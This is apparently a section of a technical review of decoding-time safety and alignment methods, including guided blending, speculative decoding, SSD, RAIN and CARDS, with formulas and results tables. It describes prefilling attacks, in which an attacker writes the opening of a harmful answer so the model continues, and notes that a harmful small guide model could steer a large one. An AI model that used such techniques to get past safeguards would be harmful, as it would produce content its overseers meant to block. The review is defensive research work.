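The table shows invented probabilities for the credit card question. The base model's top probability is 0.38, below the threshold, so the program intervenes.

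| | Sure | Well | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Confident guidance model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Blend with the confident guidance model | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Hesitant guidance model | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Blend with the hesitant guidance model | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

For the confident guidance model, α is 0.70 ÷ (0.38 + 0.70) + 0.1 · 0.28, or 0.65 + 0.03 = 0.68. "Sorry" then gets 0.32 · 0.28 + 0.68 · 0.70, or about 0.56, and wins easily. For the hesitant guidance model, α is 0.40 ÷ 0.78 + 0.03, or 0.54, and "Sure" narrowly wins. NUDGING would choose "Sorry" in both cases.

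The weighting formula measures confidence rather than correctness, although Gan and colleagues describe it as quality-aware. A guidance model that is confident in a wrong token therefore gets more weight. In this example, the weighting also turns a hesitant refusal into compliance.

### Gains that shrink on the full tests

Gan and colleagues ran their main comparison on 100 examples from each benchmark and repeated it on the full test sets for three pairs of models. The table shows both sets of results. The guidance models have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the base models have 8 or 9 billion. The margin is half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the full test.

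| Test, guidance model and base model | NUDGING, 100 examples | BlendIn, 100 examples | NUDGING, full test | BlendIn, full test | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen and Llama | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GSM8K, Qwen and Gemma | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K, Llama and Gemma | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen and Llama | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
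| TruthfulQA, Qwen and Gemma | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama and Gemma | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| XSTest, Qwen and Llama | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| XSTest, Qwen and Gemma | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| XSTest, Llama and Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

On the full tests, six of the nine differences disappear and the other three are well within the margin. The paper's headline gain of "up to 50%" is the rise from 0.10 to 0.15 in the last row, or five more prompts out of a hundred, and it disappears on the full set. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the full-test improvements are modest and not consistently significant. They also correctly note that BlendIn never did worse than NUDGING on these tests, which makes it a safe substitute but not a clear improvement.

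Training the base model raised scores much more than BlendIn did. On the 100 GSM8K examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.11 alone, 0.31 with BlendIn and a Qwen guide, and 0.87 after ordinary alignment training, so BlendIn closed about a quarter of the gap between the base and trained models. The best pair in the table, Gemma with a Llama guide, scored 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the trained Gemma.

The XSTest scores are hard to interpret. A random sample of 100 prompts can't plausibly give 0.10 when the full set gives 0.90, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed between the two runs. XSTest has 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless but sound dangerous and 200 are harmful. The margins of error on the full test imply only about 250 prompts, so it may have used just the harmless ones. If so, its scores show how often a model answers harmless prompts but don't measure how well it refuses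 harmful ones.

### Testing every pair

Nobody has found a way to tell in advance which models will work together. Gan and colleagues expected problems when the guidance model's suggestions ranked low among the base model's candidates, but these rankings didn't predict performance on any of the six benchmarks. They conclude that developers have to test each pair and recommend using the intervention rate as an early warning. If it exceeds 20% and the results are poor, they suggest tuning the weight and threshold on 100 examples. The developer tries fixed weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, keeps the best, and then tries thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The six runs take about five minutes each, or about half an hour in total.

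That is quick for one pair and one task. Tuning every pairing of five base models with three possible guides means 15 pairs and takes seven and a half hours, and the work has to be repeated for each task because the best settings differ. A hundred examples also give only a rough estimate. A score of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is larger than most of the differences the tuning is supposed to find, and picking the best of six noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's score. Comparing settings on the same examples removes only some of this noise.

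The published figures are too inconsistent to show how much the settings matter. Gan and colleagues report two sets of full-test scores for what should be the same configuration, the Qwen-guided Llama model with the default threshold and the automatic weight. Their main table gives 0.29 on GSM8K and 0.47 on TruthfulQA, but their separate test of different settings gives 0.12 and 0.30. They don't explain the difference. If the lower scores are correct, BlendIn with its default settings did far worse than NUDGING on both benchmarks. If the higher scores are correct, the settings test exaggerates how much a developer could gain by changing the defaults.

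The follow-up study shows that an untested pair of models can perform far worse than the main model alone. Gan and colleagues used BlendIn to guide Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model from Mistral, with four general models of similar size. Alone, Mathstral solved 79.0% of GSM8K problems. With guides from Mistral, Meta and Google it solved about 76%, but with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B it solved only 27.7%. In 85% of the wrong answers, the correct number appeared somewhere in the text, but the model kept writing and the scoring program picked up a later number, so most of the failures weren't arithmetic mistakes.

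Gan and colleagues think that the guidance model overrides the base model's decision to stop. This can't be the whole explanation, since BlendIn shouldn't intervene when the base model is confident that it has finished. Different model families also mark the end of an answer with different tokens, which may have contributed. A better scoring program would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but users would still have had to read the extra text. The same problem led Fei and colleagues to add their compute-intensive lookahead.

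### Following instructions and refusing harmful requests

Most of these tests measure whether a model follows an instruction and gets the right answer, and far less of the evidence concerns safety. Fei and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers to safety-critical prompts and found that guidance made the base models much safer, about as safe as aligned models. They caution that they haven't thoroughly examined broader issues such as bias, and that a small model trained to be harmful could steer a large base model in the same way.

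Those base models had no safety training. The follow-up by Gan and colleagues looked at specialist models, whose safety training may have worn off when developers trained them further in their field. With both NUDGING and BlendIn, they used guides from the same family as each specialist, which should favour both methods.

| Specialist and measure | Base alone | NUDGING | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
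| Programming, share of insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics, appropriate answers on XSTest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Medicine, refusals of unsafe questions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

BlendIn made no measurable difference to any of the three models, and NUDGING made a small one. The mathematics and medical models left little room for improvement, so the programming model is the most informative case. On that model, NUDGING reduced the share of insecure code by one percentage point, or about four of the 351 tests.

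One likely reason is that uncertainty is a poor sign of danger. A model trained on large amounts of code can write an insecure function or malware with high confidence at every token, in which case neither method calls the guidance model. Raising the threshold would catch more such cases but also hand over more tokens that the specialist was getting right. This follows from the rule itself, so it applies to any method that calls a second model only when the base model is uncertain. It matters less for tone and format, where untrained base models tend to be uncertain.

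### Other ways to choose the moment

The top probability is a crude measure of uncertainty. If it is 0.4, the remaining 0.6 might be split between two other tokens or spread over sixty. Entropy, the sum of −p · log p over all tokens, distinguishes the two cases. It is about 1.1 if two tokens have 0.3 each and 3.1 if sixty have 0.01 each. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared several signals and found entropy the most reliable, while rules based on a token's position worked only partly. Its guidance, however, comes from a trained value function. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* keeps NUDGING's trigger but takes its guidance from a reward model. Both methods therefore require the kind of training that NUDGING avoids.

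Another option is to look at the guide's confidence instead of the base model's. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TUSA, a method built around a guide with four million parameters. Earlier researchers had designed this guide to accept or reject each token the base model proposes. It must be trained with reinforcement learning, and its decisions were close to random at most positions.

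TUSA acts on the guide's verdict only if the guide is fairly confident and the proposed word is fairly rare. It measures confidence as log 2 minus the entropy of the verdict, which is 0 for a 50–50 verdict and 0.37 for a 90–10 verdict. It multiplies this by a score between 0 and 1 for the word's rarity, so it mostly ignores words like "the". It intervenes when the product is high compared with the average for the previous ten tokens.

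On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the guide's runs per token by 70%, from 5.4 to 1.6, but answers took about as long as before. The base model accounted for 94% of the running time, so even removing the guide could have saved only about 6%. Skipping a guide this small is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the answers.

By that standard the results are mixed. TUSA had a better overall preference score than constant guidance in 14 of 15 comparisons on safety benchmarks, which covered five base models. But that score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and most of the gain came from helpfulness. Harmlessness fell in eight of the nine comparisons with Mistral models and in one of the other six. For Mistral 7B v0.2 on one benchmark, helpfulness rose by 29 points and harmlessness fell by 20. The Llama models mostly improved on both measures.

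Zhu and colleagues also tried skipping the same number of tokens at random. This did 6 to 12 points worse than TUSA on average across the three benchmarks, so the choice of tokens matters. But in most cases, the settings that worked best for safety still applied guidance to more than half of the tokens, far more than the 10% that NUDGING typically needs to get a base model to follow instructions.

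## Can drafting and verifying tokens recover the lost time?

A blend can recover much of the time it loses if the smaller model drafts several tokens ahead and the larger one checks them all at once. Researchers invented this technique, called speculative decoding, to speed up a single large model, but a blend needs a different rule for accepting tokens.

### How a small model speeds up a large one

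Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, start from the observation that even hard text contains easy stretches, which a small model can predict well. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A small drafting model writes a few tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model reads the whole draft in one forward pass, which gives its next-token distribution at every position.
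3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and accepts or rejects each token.
4. At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token.

Drafting several tokens and verifying them together saves time because a pass over four tokens takes hardly longer than a pass over one. The check only compares probabilities and doesn't test whether the text is harmful.

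Let q(w) be the drafting model's probability for token w and p(w) the large model's. The acceptance rule is

probability of accepting w = min(1, p(w) ÷ q(w))

After a rejection, the program draws the replacement in proportion to max(0, p(w) − q(w)), which is the probability that the draft left uncovered.

Suppose the guidance model from the credit card example drafts for the base model. It proposes "Sure" 10% of the time and "Well" 20% of the time, and the program always accepts these because the base model gives them higher probabilities. It proposes "Sorry" 70% of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or in 20% of all cases. In the other 50% of cases, the program rejects "Sorry" and makes up the shortfall in the other two words, choosing "Sure" in 40% of all cases and "Well" in 10%. The final probabilities are 0.50 for "Sure", 0.30 for "Well" and 0.20 for "Sorry",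 the same as the base model's.

The acceptance rate here is 50%. Under the simpler rule for greedy decoding, the program accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's top choice. If the program accepts the whole draft, it can take one more token, called the bonus token, because the large model's pass has also produced a distribution for the next position.

Leviathan and colleagues made T5-XXL, an older Google model, two to three times as fast without changing its outputs. Speedups vary with the drafting method. For Vicuna-33B, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports speedups of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times with a separate drafting model and more than 2 times with EAGLE. EAGLE trains a small add-on to draft from the large model's internal features. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites schedulers that adjust the draft length to server traffic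 and achieve speedups of more than 3 times.

### Does an unsafe drafting model make the output unsafe?

Under the acceptance rule, the drafting model should affect only speed. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether this holds in vLLM for safety-related prompts. Temperature zero means greedy decoding.

He trained a 1B Llama model on human preferences with the labels reversed, so it learned to prefer the worse answers. On its own, it refused 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal version. He then used each version to draft for the same 3B Llama model. All 4,006 outputs were identical to the last byte, and the 3B model refused 79% of the harmful requests with either draft.

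In the main test with strict acceptance, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs were identical to those of the large model running alone. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding, because 16-bit arithmetic can give slightly different results when a program groups the calculations differently. Only ten of the differing outputs had a different safety classification.

The test covers greedy decoding in one serving program, with large models of up to 3 billion parameters. Another run used a 70B model, but that model was not run alone for comparison. For a single pair of models, the test could have missed differences smaller than about 7 percentage points, though this limit does not apply to the byte-by-byte comparison of the two drafts.

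The result also means that ordinary speculative decoding can't align a model. A well-aligned drafting model influences the output no more than a badly aligned one. To use the drafting model's alignment, the program has to check the draft against something other than the base model's distribution.

### Checking the draft against a blend

The acceptance rule works for any distribution that the program can calculate. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, therefore replace the large model's distribution p with the blended distribution r:

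probability of accepting w = min(1, r(w) ÷ q(w))

The program draws each replacement token w with probability proportional to max(0, r(w) − q(w)). It can calculate the blended distribution r without extra model passes, because drafting has already produced q and checking produces p. The final text has the same distribution as text blended token by token.

In the credit card example, an equal-weight average gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. The program now accepts "Sorry" with probability 0.45 ÷ 0.70, and the overall acceptance rate rises from 50% to 75%. The draft fits the blend better because the drafting model's distribution makes up half of the blend.

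When the blend is an average of probabilities, the acceptance rate is at least the drafting model's weight. The blended probability r(w) is that weight times the drafting model's probability q(w), plus a nonnegative contribution from the other model, so r(w) ÷ q(w) is never smaller than the weight. At equal weights, the program therefore accepts at least half of the drafted tokens. Logit averages and offsets have no such guarantee because they can push a token's probability close to zero.

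The speed depends on three numbers. Let a be the acceptance rate, g the number of tokens in a draft, and c the time for one pass of the drafting model divided by the time for one pass of the large model. A round of drafting and checking takes 1 + cg, measured in passes of the large model. It always produces one token, because even a rejection leads to a replacement. It produces a second if the program accepts the first drafted token, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. The average is

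1 + a + a² + … + a^(g − 1) = (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

An ordinary blend takes 1 + c per token, so

gain over ordinary blending = (1 − a^g)(1 + c) ÷ ((1 − a)(1 + cg))

For a 1B guidance model and an 8B base model, c is about 0.125 if time is proportional to size. With four-token drafts and an acceptance rate of 0.8, a round produces 2.95 tokens in the time of 1.5 base-model passes. Blending without drafting takes 1.125 passes per token, so drafting is about 2.2 times as fast. At an acceptance rate of 0.5, it is about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the draft length raises the speedup to 2.3 times at the 0.8 rate but lowers it to 1.1 times at the 0.5 rate, because the program discards more of the draft.

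In basic software, c is larger than the model sizes suggest. If c were 0.5, the gain at an acceptance rate of 0.8 would fall from 2.2 to about 1.5.

The formula leaves out the bonus token, which follows the large model's distribution rather than the blend's. Fu and colleagues use this token as the first of a new draft, which the small model then checks, so the two models take turns drafting. This matters most when the models are equally large. If each drafts one token at a time, a token takes one pass after an acceptance and two after a rejection, so the gain is 2 ÷ (2 − a). It is at least 1.33 times for an equal-weight average and cannot exceed 2.

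### Measured gains over ordinary blending

Fu and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of blend, an equal-weight average of probabilities and contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding subtracts 0.1 times a small model's logits from the large model's to reduce errors typical of small models. The table shows how many times faster each blend ran with their method than without it.

| Blend | Programming | Arithmetic | General knowledge | News summaries |
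|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Average, two Qwen2.5 3B models | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| Average, two Qwen2.5 1.5B models | 1.56 | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Average, three Qwen2.5 1.5B models | 1.85 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| Contrastive, Llama 3 8B and 1B, greedy | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| Contrastive, Llama 3 8B and 1B, sampling | 1.65 | 1.44 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
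| Contrastive, Llama 2 7B and 68M, greedy | 1.26 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Contrastive, Llama 2 7B and 68M, sampling | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.11 |

The headline speedups are 1.34 to 1.85 times for averages and 1.11 to 2.23 times for contrastive decoding, although the three-model average reached only 1.27 times on summaries. Programming tasks usually sped up most, because code has a strict format and the models agree more often. The two-model averages fit the estimate above, which gives 1.33 to 1.6 times for acceptance rates between 0.5 and 0.75. When the models didn't take turns, the two-model averages sped up only 1.06 to 1.27 times, and the three-model average became slightly slower.

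The result for OPT-125M and OPT-13B, two older Meta models, is harder to believe. With greedy contrastive decoding on summaries, the speedup was 3.95 times when the models took turns and 1.40 times when they did not. By the researchers' own formula, taking turns saves at most one pass of the drafting model per round, and that model has about a hundredth of the large one's parameters, so something else must explain most of the difference.

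None of these tests measured alignment. The closest test averaged Llama 2 with Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2. The conference version of the paper, *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation*, lists decoding-time realignment among the methods that speculation can speed up. This is possible in principle, but a strong weight moves the blend away from both models. In the contrastive decoding tests, subtracting more of the small model's logits reduced the speedup.

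### The fair comparison

Averaging two equally large models takes about twice as long as running one of them, so a method that is 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast as ordinary blending still takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as running one model. The base model alone can also use speculative decoding, which the main serving programs now support.

The next table compares speeds for the 8B and 1B example, with drafts of four tokens and c = 0.125. A speed of 1 is that of the base model writing one token at a time. The last row includes the bonus token, which the base model can keep.

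| Method | Acceptance rate 0.5 | Acceptance rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary blend | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Blend with drafting | 1.25 | 1.97 |
| Base model alone with drafting | 1.29 | 2.24 |

The blend with drafting is up to twice as fast as a base model that generates one token at a time. It is 3% slower at the lower acceptance rate, and 12% slower at the higher one, than a base model that also uses drafting.

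The acceptance rates may differ, however. If the same guidance model drafts in both cases and has half the weight in an average, an acceptance rate of 0.8 for the blend corresponds to 0.6 for the base model. The base model's speed would then be 1.54, which is slower than the blend. But an operator who serves only the base model would choose a drafting model that resembles it, or train an add-on like EAGLE. An operator who serves the blend has less choice, because the drafting model also has to supply the alignment.

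An operator who already keeps a small drafting model loaded can blend outputs without using more memory by replacing that model with a guidance model of the same size.

Drafting and verifying tokens takes extra computation. With drafts of four tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, both models process four tokens for every 2.95 that the program keeps, which is 36% more computation than an ordinary blend needs. At an acceptance rate of 0.5, they do more than twice as much computation as an ordinary blend. A lone user won't notice, but on a server already busy with arithmetic, the wasted computation reduces throughput, so operators may have to shorten the drafts or switch them off.

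### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses drafting in a defense aimed mainly at prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. Many aligned models refuse only in their opening words, so they continue if the attacker supplies a compliant opening.

The method, SSD, trains only a small model. The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. The tuned model then drafts three tokens at a time for a larger chat model with the same vocabulary.

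SSD scores tokens with a weighted combination of the two models' probabilities, as SafeDecoding does, but it changes the candidates and the weight during the answer. It starts by considering mainly tokens that rank high in both models, with a weight of 0.3 for the small model. If none of the large model's top few tokens is among them, it uses the large model's candidates instead, which protects facts that the small model doesn't know. After every seven tokens, the program counts how many of them came from accepted drafts. A low share suggests that the small model is trying to refuse while the large one complies. The program then considers the top ten tokens of either model and raises the weight to 0.8. (The printed algorithm has this comparison the wrong way round.)

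The output therefore doesn't follow either model's distribution or a fixed average of the two. In the experiments, the program always took the highest-scoring token. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker supplied 20 tokens. "Fine-tuned" means the large model itself had the same kind of safety training as TinyLlama. For Llama 3.1, a 1B Llama model replaced TinyLlama.

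| Large model | Undefended | SafeDecoding | Fine-tuned | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | 30.6 | – | 5.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | – | 1.5 | 5.9 |

SafeDecoding hardly helped because it guides only the first few tokens. It did better than SSD against ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna, where the most effective attack on SSD succeeded in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% when the same attack was used on SafeDecoding.

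SSD caused little over-refusal. Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 20.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest with SSD, 20.0% without it, and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. SSD did more harm to arithmetic, lowering the GSM8K score from 32.3 to 26.5 for Llama 2 13B and from 81.8 to 75.2 for Llama 3.1. Direct fine-tuning cut the Llama 3.1 score to 10.3, but a drop that large suggests a bad training recipe more than a general drawback of fine-tuning.

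On 50 prompts, SSD cut the time per token to 0.92 times that of the undefended model for Vicuna, 0.89 times for Llama 2 7B and 0.71 times for Llama 2 13B. SSD made these models safer and faster, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with ordinary speculative decoding on the same models, which might well have been faster still. The 13B model's speedup of about 1.4 times is towards the low end of what a separate drafting model achieved for Vicuna-33B.

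### Reward-shifted speculative sampling

In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) also train only the drafting model. They fine-tune it on the preferred answers in a set of human comparisons, then align it with DPO. Under the ordinary acceptance rule, an aligned drafting model would only slow generation. For OPT-6.7B, using one reduced the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%.

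Their method, SSS, draws the draft from the aligned small model but calculates the acceptance probability from the small model as it was before DPO:

probability of accepting w = min(1, p(w) ÷ u(w))

Here u(w) is the probability under that earlier version. The program accepts a token readily if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did before preference training. The goal is to sample from the large model's distribution multiplied by the factor by which DPO changed the small model's probabilities. Proxy-tuning applies the same change as an offset to the logits. Li and colleagues say the method needs only a drafting model and a target model, but this rule also requires running the earlier version of the small model.

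SSS provably reaches the optimum of preference training for the large model if the small model is perfectly aligned and the probabilities add up to one without rescaling. The second condition generally doesn't hold, so the result is an approximation. In the credit card example, the offset before rescaling gives 0.125, 0.15 and 0.70, or 0.975 in total. SSS would produce "Sure" 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the rescaled offset, which is a small error.

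The table gives the average score from a separate reward model and the seconds per answer, for answers of up to 128 tokens. In best-of-N, a reward model chose from ten answers for Llama and five for OPT.

| Large model | Alone | Ordinary speculative decoding | SSS | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63, 6.5 s | 5.74, 7.6 s | 6.14, 10.7 s | 6.37, 58.0 s |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21, 5.5 s | 2.00, 3.1 s | 3.88, 7.8 s | 3.28, 22.7 s |
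| OPT-13B | 3.13, 9.5 s | 3.85, 14.9 s | 4.06, 13.6 s | 3.49, 69.4 s |

SSS's reported speedups of 2.9 to 5.4 times are relative to best-of-N. SSS took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the large model alone. It needed about 115 passes of the large model, OPT-6.7B, for answers of up to 128 tokens, so drafting saved few passes.

The rewards come from a single run and look unreliable. Ordinary speculative decoding doesn't change the model's output distribution, so it shouldn't lower the reward of OPT-6.7B from 3.21 to 2.00 or raise that of OPT-13B from 3.13 to 3.85. Those differences are as large as most of the gains credited to SSS. The reward reflects both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the experiments didn't test safety separately.

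### Persona-judge

*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. It runs one model with two prompts, for example one for helpful answers and one for harmless answers. The model drafts four tokens under the first prompt and checks them under the second. Then the prompts swap roles.

Persona-judge keeps the ordinary acceptance rule, so each token follows the distribution of whichever prompt is used to check it, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The method therefore switches between the two preferences every few tokens instead of averaging them. If the roles stayed fixed, sampling would give the same distribution as the checking prompt alone.

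On a set of test prompts, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.93 over four reward scores with Persona-judge and 0.87 without it. Nearly all of the improvement was in helpfulness. The two harmlessness scores barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.98 and from 0.83 to 0.82. GPT-4, however, preferred the method's answers for harmlessness in 98% of comparisons, apparently against the original model's answers. Draft lengths of one to six tokens gave averages between 0.82 and 0.93, with no clear trend. The 0.93 comes from the best length, so part of the improvement may be chance.

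The only reported times are 8.8 seconds with one preference, 8.9 with two and 9.1 with three, with no time given for the model alone. The method can't be faster than ordinary generation, because the drafting model is the large model itself. Even if the program accepted every token, a round would take five passes to produce five tokens. Any rejection makes the method slower than giving the model a single prompt.

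## What do repeated safety checks and multiple candidate answers cost?

A safety check adds computation without producing any tokens, because a model has to read the text and rate it as harmful or harmless. If the text fails, the program discards it, which also wastes the computation used to generate it. Verifying drafted tokens, by contrast, can save time because the pass that checks them also produces the large model's next-token probabilities.

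### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a program generates a segment of text, checks it, and generates a new one if it fails. Let generating a segment cost 1 and checking it cost v, and let p be the probability that a segment passes. The program always makes a first attempt. It makes a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1 ÷ p attempts. Each attempt costs 1 + v, so

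expected cost = (1 + v) ÷ p

If half of all segments pass and a check takes a quarter as much compute as generation, the expected compute is 1.25 ÷ 0.5, or 2.5 times that of generating once without a check. Waiting time also varies a lot, since one segment in 16 needs at least five attempts. The pass rate p depends on the request. If a base model complies with a harmful request 99% of the time, finding a refusal takes, on average, 125 times as much compute as a single unchecked attempt. Programs therefore need a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as a standard refusal.

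Checking short segments takes less compute than checking whole answers, but the check has to rate unfinished text. Suppose an answer has ten segments, each with a 90% chance of passing. Retrying each segment separately takes 1.25 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.4, units of compute. If the program checks only the finished answer, all ten segments pass together only 35% of the time, and the compute rises to 3.6 units.

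A program can also generate several candidates at once instead of waiting for one to fail. With three candidates and a p of 0.5, at least one passes 87.5% of the time. This takes 3.75 units of computation, but on parallel hardware the user waits barely longer than for a single attempt.

A segment that passes the check can still be harmful. Suppose half of all segments are harmful and the check classifies 90% of both kinds correctly. It passes half of all segments, and one in ten of those is harmful. If it classified only 60% of both kinds correctly, it would still pass half and require the same 2.5, but 40% of the segments it passed would be harmful.

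### RAIN and the model as its own judge

Li, Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid both training and a separate safety model, so they had the base model rate its own text. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, tested this on early Llama models, so their results are now history. The method repeats these steps:

1. The model proposes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The program picks one to explore, favouring continuations with good ratings, high probability and few earlier visits.
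3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the text is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" −1. The program asks twice with the options swapped, in case the model prefers one letter.
4. The program updates the average score of every continuation on that path, and of similar ones, then rewinds and searches again, looking further ahead.
5. Once the most visited continuation scores well enough, or the search reaches its limit, the program adds it to the answer.

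The table gives the percentage of answers to sensitive questions that GPT-4 rated harmless. For the "best of 500" column, the model generated 500 answers and selected the one it rated highest.

| Model | Accuracy of its own ratings | One answer | Best of 500 | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 81 | 82.2 | 88.1 | 97.0 |

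RAIN took 4.4 times as long as ordinary generation for the 30B model and 3.8 times as long for Llama 2 70B. It worked better than generating 500 separate answers and needed far less computation. Only the larger models could rate their own text reliably, while the 7B models did barely better than chance.

The 30B model's results also show a limit of the retry formula. With 82.2% of first answers harmless and 81% of ratings correct, about 95% of accepted answers should be harmless after an average of 1.4 attempts. Picking a favourite from 500 answers, a slightly different procedure, reached only 88.1%, probably because the model's errors aren't independent. If it misjudges one harmful answer to a question, it will probably misjudge the next one too, so more attempts don't help.

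Li and colleagues suggest using RAIN to write training examples and then fine-tuning the model on them, but leave this for future work. This would replace the extra computation for every answer with a one-time computation.

### Cascade Reward Sampling

A trained reward model can replace the model's evaluation of its own output. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one to accept or reject short segments. Its method, CARDS, ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token distribution rises above a threshold, or after a set length such as 32 tokens. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and higher at the start of a new one, so segments usually end at natural breaks. This helps because the reward model was trained on complete answers and scores text that stops mid-phrase less accurately.

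The reward model then scores the whole answer so far, and the program accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp((r − τ) ÷ β))

Here r is the reward, τ is a threshold that rises as the answer gets longer, and β sets how strict the rule is. With the paper's β of 0.7, a segment that scores one point below the threshold has a 24% chance of being accepted.

The table compares CARDS with other ways of using a reward model, for answers of up to 128 tokens. TreeBoN, an earlier method, searches over segments of fixed length. The first two columns show the number of forward passes per answer for a 7B Llama model, and the others show the minutes needed for 100 answers.

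| Method | Language model passes | Reward model passes | Llama 7B, minutes | Mistral 7B, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 complete answers | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 237 |
| Scoring 40 options for every token | 128 | 5,120 | 239 | 244 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96 | 63 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 | 48 |

CARDS takes about 70% less time than generating 20 answers and choosing the best, but it is still slower than ordinary generation. Based on the table, a single unguided answer from the Llama model would take about 7 seconds, one twentieth of the time for 20 answers. CARDS took 45 seconds, or 6.5 times as long as a single answer; for Mistral, it took about 4 times as long. The ratios are nearly the same when measured in passes. By the retry formula, only about 15% of the Llama model's attempts survived.

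One way Li and colleagues tried to make generation more efficient was to process several answers as a batch. This is difficult because the answers need retries at different points, so they had all answers in a batch end their segments together. With four Mistral answers per batch, the average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74, and the number of language model passes rose from 568 to 927. Best-of-20 avoids this problem because it generates each answer independently, so CARDS may lose part of its advantage over best-of-20 on a server.

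The other was a smaller reward model, with 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. With it, CARDS needed only 541 language model passes for the Llama model, but most of the improvement in the answers was lost. GPT-4 rated them 5.48 out of 10, compared with 6.28 with the larger reward model and 5.26 with no guidance.

Retrying did little for safety. On AdvBench, a set of 520 openly harmful requests, it cut the share of successful attacks from 100% to 93% for Llama and from 71% to 63% for Mistral. RAIN did no better in the same tests, with 95% and 68%. If a model almost never refuses, sampling from it again won't produce many refusals. Blending avoids this problem by making refusals more likely before any check.

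### ALIGNBEAM step by step

ALIGNBEAM combines a blend with several candidates and a check. Chawla and colleagues designed it for pairs of models with different vocabularies, and they use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as both the guidance model and the judge. To answer a question, the program does the following:

1. It takes the guidance model's 50 most likely next tokens, turns each into text and converts the text into the base model's tokens. By default it drops any token that doesn't become exactly one base-model token, which is about 12% of them for models from different families.
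2. It averages the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens with equal weights and rescales them.
3. It starts three candidate answers with the three most likely tokens.
4. It extends each candidate by five more tokens, always taking the most likely token in the blend.
5. The base model completes all three candidates alone. If a candidate already opens with a standard refusal, the program cuts it off about 20 tokens later, because an untrained base model tends to ramble after refusing.
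6. The judge rates the harm in each candidate from 1 to 5, and the program returns the safest one.

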